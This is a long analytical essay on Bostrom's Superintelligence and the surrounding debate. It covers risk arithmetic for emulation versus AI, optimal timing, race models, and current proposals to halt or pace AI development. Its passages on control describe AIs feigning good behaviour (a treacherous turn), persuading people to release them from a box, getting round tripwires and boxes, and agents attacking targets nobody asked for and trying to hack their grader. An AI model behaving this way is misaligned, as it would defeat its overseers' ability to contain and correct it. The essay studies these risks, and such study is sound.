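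Funding emulation research might also produce neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI before any emulation. Bostrom uses the term "technology coupling" (p. 237) for cases like this, where work on one technology tends to bring about another. He suspects that neuromorphic AI would be worse than either emulation or AI designed from scratch. Its makers could assemble pieces copied from the brain without understanding the whole, and the result wouldn't have human motives by default.

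Even if the research did produce emulations, AI would still follow, and people would have to survive two transitions instead of one. The emulations might make the second transition safer. If the leading project were six months ahead and its emulations thought 100,000 times faster than people, the emulations could spend 50,000 years of their own time on the control problem before a rival caught up.

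To use invented numbers, AI might carry a 30% risk if it comes first. If emulation comes first, it might carry a 15% risk, and AI might then carry a 20% risk because emulated researchers have prepared for it. The total risk with emulation first would be 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, which is slightly worse than going straight to AI, although each transition is safer.

If the emulated researchers could cut the risk from AI to 10%, the total risk would fall to 23.5%, and developing emulation first would look better. But this assumes that a push for emulation succeeds. In the next table, the push has an even chance of producing neuromorphic AI instead. The table also includes a second set of figures for someone who is very pessimistic about how people would handle AI.

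| Invented risk | Moderate figures | Pessimistic figures |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch comes first | 30% | 60% |
| Emulation | 15% | 15% |
| AI after emulation | 10% | 30% |
| Emulation first, both transitions together | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| Neuromorphic AI comes first | 40% | 70% |
| A push for emulation that works half the time | 31.8% | 55.3% |

On the moderate figures, people should push for emulation only if the push has at least a 61% chance of working, but on the pessimistic figures a 50% chance is enough.

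Bostrom's own conclusion is similar. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later post for the online reading group, he thinks the case for promoting emulation is better if:

- one is pessimistic about people solving the control problem
- one isn't very worried about neuromorphic AI, a second transition or multipolar outcomes
- emulation and AI would otherwise arrive at about the same time
- one wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

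This is a demanding list, and the condition about timing no longer holds, since AI is now far ahead.

Bostrom was more doubtful here than Salamon and others connected with the Institute, who had tended to see emulation as the safer route.

### What the Institute did with the principle

In this case, the Institute borrowed the idea from Bostrom. In their 2012 overview, Muehlhauser and Salamon cited his 2002 principle and generalized it to "differential intellectual progress", which holds that work that reduces risk should outpace work that increases it. They included philosophy because they argued that people also needed to solve some problems in decision theory and the theory of value before anyone built a superhuman AI.

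The broader version suits AI better, because a good theory of what goals to give a machine isn't really a technology. Bostrom reasons similarly in the book, where he says that what may matter is how much intellectual progress people have made on the control problem by the intelligence explosion (p. 235).

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky had also advised readers to consider which technologies they would like to see first, to the extent that they could speed them up or slow them down. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance*, Yudkowsky (2013) applied this kind of thinking to the whole economy and suspected that slower growth would be good news.

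He reasoned that Friendly AI probably depends on a long series of insights, each building on the last, while people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces. Extra researchers would therefore speed up unfriendly AI more. Suppose Friendly AI takes 30 successive discoveries, at a year each, and unfriendly AI takes 4,000 researcher-years of work that people can share out. With 100 researchers, unfriendly AI takes 40 years, so Friendly AI arrives a decade earlier. If a richer world employs 200, unfriendly AI takes 20 years and arrives a decade before Friendly AI.

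Yudkowsky wanted to know whether a good person should promote economic growth when they had the chance. The question bothered him enough that he hesitated to publish his own ideas for improving a country's growth. He wasn't proposing that anyone deliberately hold back the economy, which he thought would be risky and have very little effect.

In the comments, one reader gave Yudkowsky's whole chain of assumptions less than a 1% chance of being true. Yudkowsky replied that almost anything looks improbable if a critic lists enough supposedly necessary steps and ignores other ways it could happen. Other commenters thought poorer societies would be more bitter, less cooperative and more willing to gamble on new technology. Grace also told her *Superintelligence* reading group that she thought the effect went in the opposite direction from the one Yudkowsky claimed.

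Another commenter pointed out that slowing everything equally would only postpone the outcome. Bostrom makes the same point about speeding everything up. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on whether safety research is harder to divide among many people. *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a blog post about his argument, also singles out this step. His guess that safety research is harder to divide was reasonable in 2013, but he had no measurements to support it.

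People at the Institute drew practical conclusions from the guess. Muehlhauser relied on it when he suggested that making people smarter would probably do more harm than good. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion, although he too thought that safety research needed unusual insight. They disagreed about whether smarter people would do good enough safety research to make up for having less time to do it.

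Yudkowsky may in turn have had some influence on Bostrom. He wrote in 2013 that brute-force computing power would probably help unfriendly AI more than Friendly AI, and Bostrom made a similar argument against faster hardware a year later in *Superintelligence*.

### People alive today

In most of chapter 14, Bostrom takes what he calls the impersonal perspective (p. 228), from which future people count as much as present ones and it is very good for more happy people to exist. From a person-affecting perspective, only people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide count. Delay is much worse from this perspective, because nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century unless medicine improves enormously, and a superintelligence might save them. Bostrom therefore concludes that the person-affecting perspective favours speed (pp. 245–246).

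Bostrom had seen the problem in 2002, when he observed in an endnote to *Existential Risks* that about 150,000 people die every day. If a good future has to include many of the people alive now, he wrote, those deaths may be part of an existential disaster that is already happening.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

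His simplest model supposes that people have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

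People could also wait while researchers made it safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
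|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

If safety research progresses slowly, waiting usually gains too little to be worth the deaths in the meantime, and if it progresses quickly, a short wait is enough.

Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst-off tends to shorten the wait, because the old and the sick have less time left. He also says that a breakthrough against ageing that didn't need superintelligence could lengthen it, since fewer people would die while they waited.

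Bostrom also expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the actual system to test, so a pause of months or a few years at that stage would be more useful than the same pause earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is still advice about order, because it puts testing the finished system before its full release.

He warns that a badly run pause could backfire. For example, development might move to less scrupulous groups, or hardware might keep improving so that AI advanced suddenly when the pause ended. He also says his models don't, on their own, support any particular policy.

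Many readers were unconvinced. In his blog post *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accused Bostrom of "assuming away almost all moral and practical problems" and expected people to quote the surgery comparison as a reason for speed and forget the caveats. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as the whole truth, but that it might be part of a more plausible view and was worth studying separately.

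That is a fair defence of the calculation, but much of the result depends on leaving out future generations. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9%. In Bostrom's model, about 2.5% of the people alive today would die during that year, so as a group they would do better to go ahead. But if thousands of generations could follow them, raising the chance that those generations ever live by one percentage point would matter far more. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be best from the impersonal perspective if it reduced existential risk. In a note above the version posted for discussion, he says he had planned to analyse timing from that perspective too, but set it aside because the paper was already so long.

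In Binder's 2021 model, selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than would be sensible for humanity as a whole. Better safety techniques might therefore not always reduce existential risk, presumably because they could lead such actors to go ahead sooner.

### Can people refuse a technology?

Bostrom wrote the 2026 paper partly in response to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for a worldwide ban on advanced AI in 2025. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the companion site to their book, gives nuclear power as an example of a technology that people have held back. On this view, AI could be stopped too, but people haven't done so because they don't yet understand the threat.

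Bostrom notes that the ban would have no end date, but that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest first creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the transition. This puts smarter people first and superintelligence much later, so Yudkowsky is now applying Bostrom's principle of a preferred order of inventions more drastically than Bostrom does.

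Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, disputes the premise from 2002 that people can't stop a technology with large commercial potential. Commercial potential depends partly on laws and markets that people can change. Nielsen therefore thinks bans deserve more serious consideration.

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom thought bans were hardest to enforce on technologies that don't need rare materials or large factories. This gives some support to the idea that a ban on the most advanced AI could be enforced, since those systems currently need enormous data centres, which are much easier to find than a secret laboratory. That advantage might not last, and Bostrom warns in 2026 that a long pause could end with people able to run dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

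Some employees of AI companies want to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in a newsletter that more than 1,300 of them asked the US government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Building those tools before anyone needs them would be a modest use of Bostrom's principle. It wouldn't slow AI by itself, but it would give governments a better chance of slowing it if they later decided to.

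## Control as a problem of agency, rivalry and cooperation

Delaying superintelligence is useful only if people use the extra time to make it safer. In chapter 9, Bostrom treats making it safer as a version of the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act in its interest.

### Two agency problems

A project to build superintelligence has two agency problems (pp. 127–128). The first is between its sponsors and its developers. A government that pays for the project might worry that a programmer will sabotage the AI or secretly build it to obey someone else. Bostrom thinks ordinary management can deal with this, for example through background checks, records of every code change and independent audits. The second is between the project and the AI, which he calls the control problem.

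Ordinary management won't solve the second problem. An employer can give a new accountant small accounts at first, and larger ones after a few years of honest work. But an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well throughout any such trial so that it would be released.

The first problem can also make the second harder to solve. Precautions against disloyal staff cost money and slow the work down, so a project in a close race might skip them (p. 128). The Institute's main arguments deal mainly with what an AI would do and little with sponsors and developers.

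Hanson later used the economics of agency against a forecast by Paul Christiano, in which increasingly capable AIs leave people worse and worse off. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he wrote that he knew of nothing in the large academic literature on agency to suggest that the losses would be catastrophic. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, a forum post, examines whether the same research counts against Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's scenario. The research probably has less to offer there, since a principal can usually sack or sue a disloyal agent, whereas legal and economic penalties can't restrain an AI that has a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom points out (p. 131).

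### Limiting the AI or choosing its goals

Bostrom divides the possible solutions into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals (p. 143).

| Family | Method | What the project does | A weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Cuts the AI off from the outside world | It may persuade someone to let it out |
| Capability control | Incentives | Rewards it for cooperating | It may seize the rewards |
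| Capability control | Stunting | Keeps it slow or short of information | A very weak AI isn't much use |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Shuts it down at signs of danger | It may find a way round them |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Writes out the rules or values it should follow | Nobody knows how to write them correctly |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Gives it a modest goal with few side effects | "Few side effects" is hard to define |
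| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Has it work out the right goal, as in CEV | The procedure may be flawed |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Makes a mind with decent motives smarter | The motives may not survive |

Even a simple box could have unexpected flaws. An AI with no robot arms and no internet connection might still send radio signals by moving electrons around in its own circuits, so Bostrom would also put it in a metal cage (pp. 129–130). This flaw is easy to fix once somebody points it out, but there may be others nobody has noticed. If people are allowed to speak to the AI, it could also persuade one of them to let it out.

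In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to demonstrate that an AI could persuade people to release it from confinement. He played the AI in typed conversations with volunteers who were confident they could refuse, and the first two both let him out. He kept the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge how he did it, and someone playing a game has less reason to hold firm than a real gatekeeper. But a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than he was.

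Yudkowsky thought the work should start with designing an AI's goals correctly rather than with restraining it, because a Friendly AI wouldn't want to break out. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he criticised what he called the "adversarial attitude", in which people imagine an AI straining against the rules they have given it.

Some of the Institute's supporters were also interested in restraint. One of them, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, told Karnofsky in 2011 that he would like researchers to develop tripwires, which would stay hidden from an AI and shut it down if it behaved unexpectedly (GiveWell 2011). Bostrom suggests several kinds in the book, including a fake internet port that switches the system off if the AI tries to use it (pp. 137–138). He also warns that a tripwire achieves nothing if impatient managers turn the AI back on.

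Bostrom ends up close to Yudkowsky's position. At the start of chapter 12 he calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" (p. 185), because a superintelligence would probably get round any restraint eventually. The AI's motivation therefore has to be right, as the Institute had always argued. But temporary measures could matter a great deal while a project is testing an AI that isn't yet superintelligent. Someone who followed Bostrom's advice would spend money on boxes and tripwires, which the Institute considered a weak substitute for good design.

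### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In chapter 10 Bostrom asks what sort of system would be easiest to control. Suppose a government wants a cure for a disease. It could ask an oracle, which only answers questions, to describe a drug. It could order a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for the next one, to make the drug. Or it could build a sovereign, which would act on its own indefinitely to improve people's health. A tool would be a much more powerful version of ordinary software for finding drugs, with no goals of its own.

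These types are less distinct than they sound (pp. 149–150). An oracle could explain how to do whatever a genie would have done, or even write the code for a genie. A genie could act as an oracle if people only ordered it to answer questions. The important difference is which safety measures people can use with each.

An oracle is the easiest kind of AI to box. Its makers could load one question, let it answer and then reset it, so that it would have no reason to manipulate people into asking easier questions later (p. 146). They could also build several oracles, keep them from communicating, and trust an answer only if all of them gave it (p. 147). Oracles that lied might fail to agree, because a question can have many false answers but only one true one. Even an oracle that nobody trusted could be useful for mathematics, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

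Bostrom thinks that being able to tell a genie to stop would make it little safer than a sovereign (p. 149). If carrying out the first command has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore an order to abandon that command.

The oracle looks best so far, but Bostrom also worries that its owner could use its answers to gain enormous power (p. 150). A sovereign's makers could design it to treat everyone fairly and resist anyone who tried to take it over, including themselves. People who mainly fear the machine should therefore prefer an oracle, while those who mainly fear its operators might prefer a sovereign. Bostrom doesn't choose between them and says more research is needed (p. 158).

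The work on oracles came largely from Oxford. Bostrom published a paper about them with Armstrong and Sandberg in 2012, and the Institute's own overview that year referred readers to that paper for a discussion of the dangers of oracles.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The strongest challenge to the Institute's approach came from outside both institutes. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend donating to the Institute.

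Karnofsky's first objection was that a "Friendly" AI would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the Institute produced a formal argument that its AI's goals were safe, and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people found no mistake in it, he put the chance of an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI above 90%. The definition of safety could be wrong, or the AI could misunderstand the world in a way that showed up only after it had begun to change it. He also argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results.

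His second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer option. Google Maps scores many possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can then take it or ignore it. It doesn't try to make anybody drive anywhere. Karnofsky divided what such a program does into two steps:

1. Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data.
2. Report the calculation in a form the user can understand.

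An agent would work out which action to take and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate these two steps, so they could build a very intelligent tool and leave out the instruction to act. They could then use the tool to work on the theory of Friendly AI, which might make the Institute's earlier work unnecessary.

Muehlhauser, who read a draft, conceded that the Institute had not clearly answered in writing the point about tools. Yudkowsky did so within a few months. He replied that the second step is much harder than it sounds, because someone has to define a good report. Suppose a program counts as successful if its predictions come true and the user's problem goes away. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies. By its own measure the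 program has succeeded, because its prediction came true and the disease is gone, at no cost.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the best plans. The complete explanation of a chess computer's move is a search through billions of positions. If a tool recommended a DNA sequence to cure cancer, no human could tell without help whether the resulting protein would fold as the tool predicted. Adding a rule that plans must be understandable would only give the program another requirement that it could satisfy in an unexpected way.

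He also thought the tool would have to be more inventive than Karnofsky imagined. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to show that every Rubik's Cube position has a solution of at most 20 moves, and to write a program that finds it. A tool that outperformed them at such tasks would need to do original research and write new programs. Making such a tool safe would require much the same skills as making an agent safe.

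In the comments, Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps doesn't think like a person either, yet anyone can read its directions. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. Even the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like, blended 107 algorithms, which would make its predictions much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that the people who worked on it had good ways of seeing why it made particular recommendations. The disagreement was partly about how quickly AI would outgrow people's ability to supervise it. Approving a plan is a real safeguard if people can understand it, but if they have to take it on trust, they may simply be carrying it out for the machine.

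In his section on tools (pp. 151–155), Bostrom reaches a conclusion close to Yudkowsky's. He argues that ordinary software is safe mainly because it is weak. Once a program can search very widely for ways to satisfy a formal test, it may find one that its users would hate. It might also plan how to search, and start by acquiring more computers and removing anyone who could interrupt it.

His best evidence comes from simple experiments (p. 154). In one, researchers used an evolutionary program, which tries out many random designs and keeps the better ones, to design a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal. The program turned the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. This met the test in a way nobody had intended, even though no agent was trying to cheat.

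Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build agents deliberately, with their values in a known place where programmers can inspect them (p. 155). Companies have since built agents deliberately, but these are large neural networks whose values developers can't simply look up.

Karnofsky's prediction has a mixed record so far. For several years the best-known AI models did little except produce text for people to use as they liked, which is close to what he expected. Then companies gave the models the ability to act, because customers wanted them to do work and not just describe it. Kolt (2026) describes OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, as a watershed because it could order groceries and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

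One recent incident also resembles the failures Bostrom feared from powerful search. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the system that graded them. Amodei runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but he adds that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry.

Karnofsky had also considered the argument that people would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their competitors. He replied that anyone that reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was to stop them from launching unsafe AI. This was a serious problem for the Institute, because even a perfect theory is useless if the leading project thinks using it would mean losing its lead.

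### A race between two teams

Bostrom gives this problem much more attention than the Institute usually did. His account in chapter 14 (pp. 246–249) draws on a model he had developed with Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI, and Carl Shulman. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race with these rules:

1. Each team has an ability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *µ*.
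2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

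Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1, neither of which knows how able either team is. Suppose both choose a safety level of 0.8, and one considers cutting it by 0.01. This raises its chance of winning by 0.01, and winning is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now 0.01 less safe, so it loses 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. It therefore makes the cut, and so does its rival. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are equal. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster that neither team wanted.

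If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses a safety level of half that ability (*s* = *c*/2), so a team with an ability of 0.6 chooses 0.3. The winner's average ability is 2/3, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the average risk is 67%. If both teams know both abilities, the leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead. That limit is 0.8 when the abilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but only 0.2 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. The average lead is 1/3, so the average risk is again 67%.

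The same formulas give the chance of disaster in other races:

| Race | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Risk usually rises with the number of teams. It always falls when there is less enmity between them or when *µ* is higher, which makes ability matter more than cutting corners. Surprisingly, risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has an extra reason to take risks.

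Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. When *e* is 0.5, *µ* is 4 and each team knows only its own ability, going from two teams to five lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, a credible promise can also reduce the risk. If one of the two teams that started at 50% makes a binding commitment to total safety, and its rival believes it, the rival wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2, where *s* is the rival's own safety level. The rival's payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. Since the rival can be fairly careful and still win two thirds of the time, the overall risk falls from 50% to 12%. The committed team also benefits, because its chance of building a successful AI rises from a quarter to a third.

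But once the rival has relaxed, the committed team could do even better by secretly lowering its safety to about 0.7, so the rival will believe the promise only if it can check. Knowing what precautions other teams are taking can therefore make a race safer, even though knowing how capable they are tends to make it more dangerous.

The model is very simple. It assumes that precautions always slow a team down, though some safety research makes an AI more useful. It also assumes that every team correctly understands the risk, which may be optimistic. Its percentages aren't forecasts, but the incentive it describes is realistic and applies even to people who fully accept the Institute's arguments.

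### The common good principle

Bostrom's answer to the race is collaboration (pp. 249–253). If rival projects joined forces, they would have less reason to hurry and more money for safety. They could also share ideas about the control problem and would be less likely to fight. A project with many sponsors would probably also spread the benefits more widely, since each sponsor would want at least a fair share.

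He thinks people should agree to this early, while nobody knows who will win (p. 253). If ten equally matched countries are racing, each can choose between a certain tenth of the benefits and a one-in-ten chance of getting everything. Most would probably take the certain tenth, especially if a race made disaster more likely. A country that was already far ahead would have much less to gain from the deal.

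Bostrom proposes a "common good principle" (p. 254), under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could still make money. For example, a company might promise that its shareholders would keep profits up to a trillion dollars a year and that the rest would go to humanity.

The principle is hard to enforce because a company could accept it and still race to win, sincerely believing that its victory was best for everyone. The principle also leaves open who should decide which ideals are widely shared, so it needs something like CEV or a political process to determine what those ideals are.

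Yudkowsky had wanted the benefits to go to everyone too, and designed CEV so that the programmers would have no special say in the result. He and Bostrom differed over who should build the AI.

The Institute originally hoped to build a Friendly AI itself. In Karnofsky's 2012 summary of its case, the Institute could use a theory of Friendliness to build one directly, or it could publish the theory so that others were more likely to build one. In his reply, Yudkowsky wrote about the team he was trying to assemble and about recruiting specialists once the Institute had enough money.

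This plan makes sense if most other projects are careless and a small group can get far enough ahead of them. It looks worse in the race model. If nobody knew any team's ability, adding a third team that behaved like the two in the first example would raise the risk from 50% to 67%. A team that refused to cut corners would help only if its rivals believed it would refuse, or if it won anyway.

The Institute was already working more openly before the book came out. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps starting on Facebook. His colleagues were running workshops and looking for technical people who might want to attend.

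### A small and secretive elite?

Goertzel accuses both Yudkowsky and Bostrom of elitism. He thinks Yudkowsky openly argues that a small elite should perhaps develop advanced AI in secret, and he sees the same attitude in the background of Bostrom's book. He also describes Bostrom as wanting heavy regulation of AI, perhaps with only a few government-approved researchers allowed to work on it.

He is partly right about Bostrom. The international project Bostrom imagines would need extremely tight security, unlike an open scientific collaboration such as CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single monitored channel (p. 253). Bostrom even says that all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed only one scientist.

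But Goertzel leaves out Bostrom's distinction between the people who do the work and the people who choose its aims. Bostrom wants the second group to be as large as possible, and in that example the United Nations General Assembly represents everyone. A secret project that answered to all governments would be very different from a private group that answered to nobody, even if both employed the same few researchers.

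The distinction would be hard to maintain in practice because sponsors who can't see what the scientists are doing have little control over them, which is the first agency problem again. Bostrom hopes that better lie detection and surveillance will eventually help, but these tools would also give the sponsors great power over everyone else. Goertzel's worry about secrecy is therefore reasonable, even though Bostrom doesn't share the Institute's old hope that a small team would act on humanity's behalf.

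### A halt or a slower race

Yudkowsky no longer wants anyone, including his own institute, to build superintelligence soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that any group that built it with methods like today's would lose control of it, and that everyone would die. They want an international treaty to halt its development. Governments would gather the most advanced computer chips in monitored facilities, and keeping more than a handful elsewhere would be illegal. Signatories would have to be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre if diplomacy failed.

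This reverses the Institute's early plan, but not its view of the danger. If nobody knows how to make the AI safe, it doesn't help if a careful team builds it first.

Amodei rejects both the old plan and the halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and its competitors feel pressure to copy them. He says explicitly that this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice.

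He also thinks commercial competition can push companies the other way, so he proposes legislation. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside AI companies, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and slow the most advanced development. The evaluators would give rivals a reason to believe each other's promises, as the two-team example requires.

Anthropic has taken some precautions without waiting for a law. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. It also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading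 American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it also shows how little time a company with a narrow lead can spend on caution.

Critics object to different parts of the plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing towards it itself, and that even its "top" is far from safe enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Amodei's company is winning. Bostrom would recognise this as a question about sponsors and developers, although here the public is in the sponsor's position without having hired the developers.

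Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that it is infeasible, that the benefits of AI are large, that companies can build AI safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. The last reason is a strong form of enmity in the race model's sense. The worse a rival's victory looks, the more risk a team will accept to prevent it. Amodei also wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. If this cooperation made a Chinese success seem less threatening, Americans would have less reason to take risks to stay ahead.
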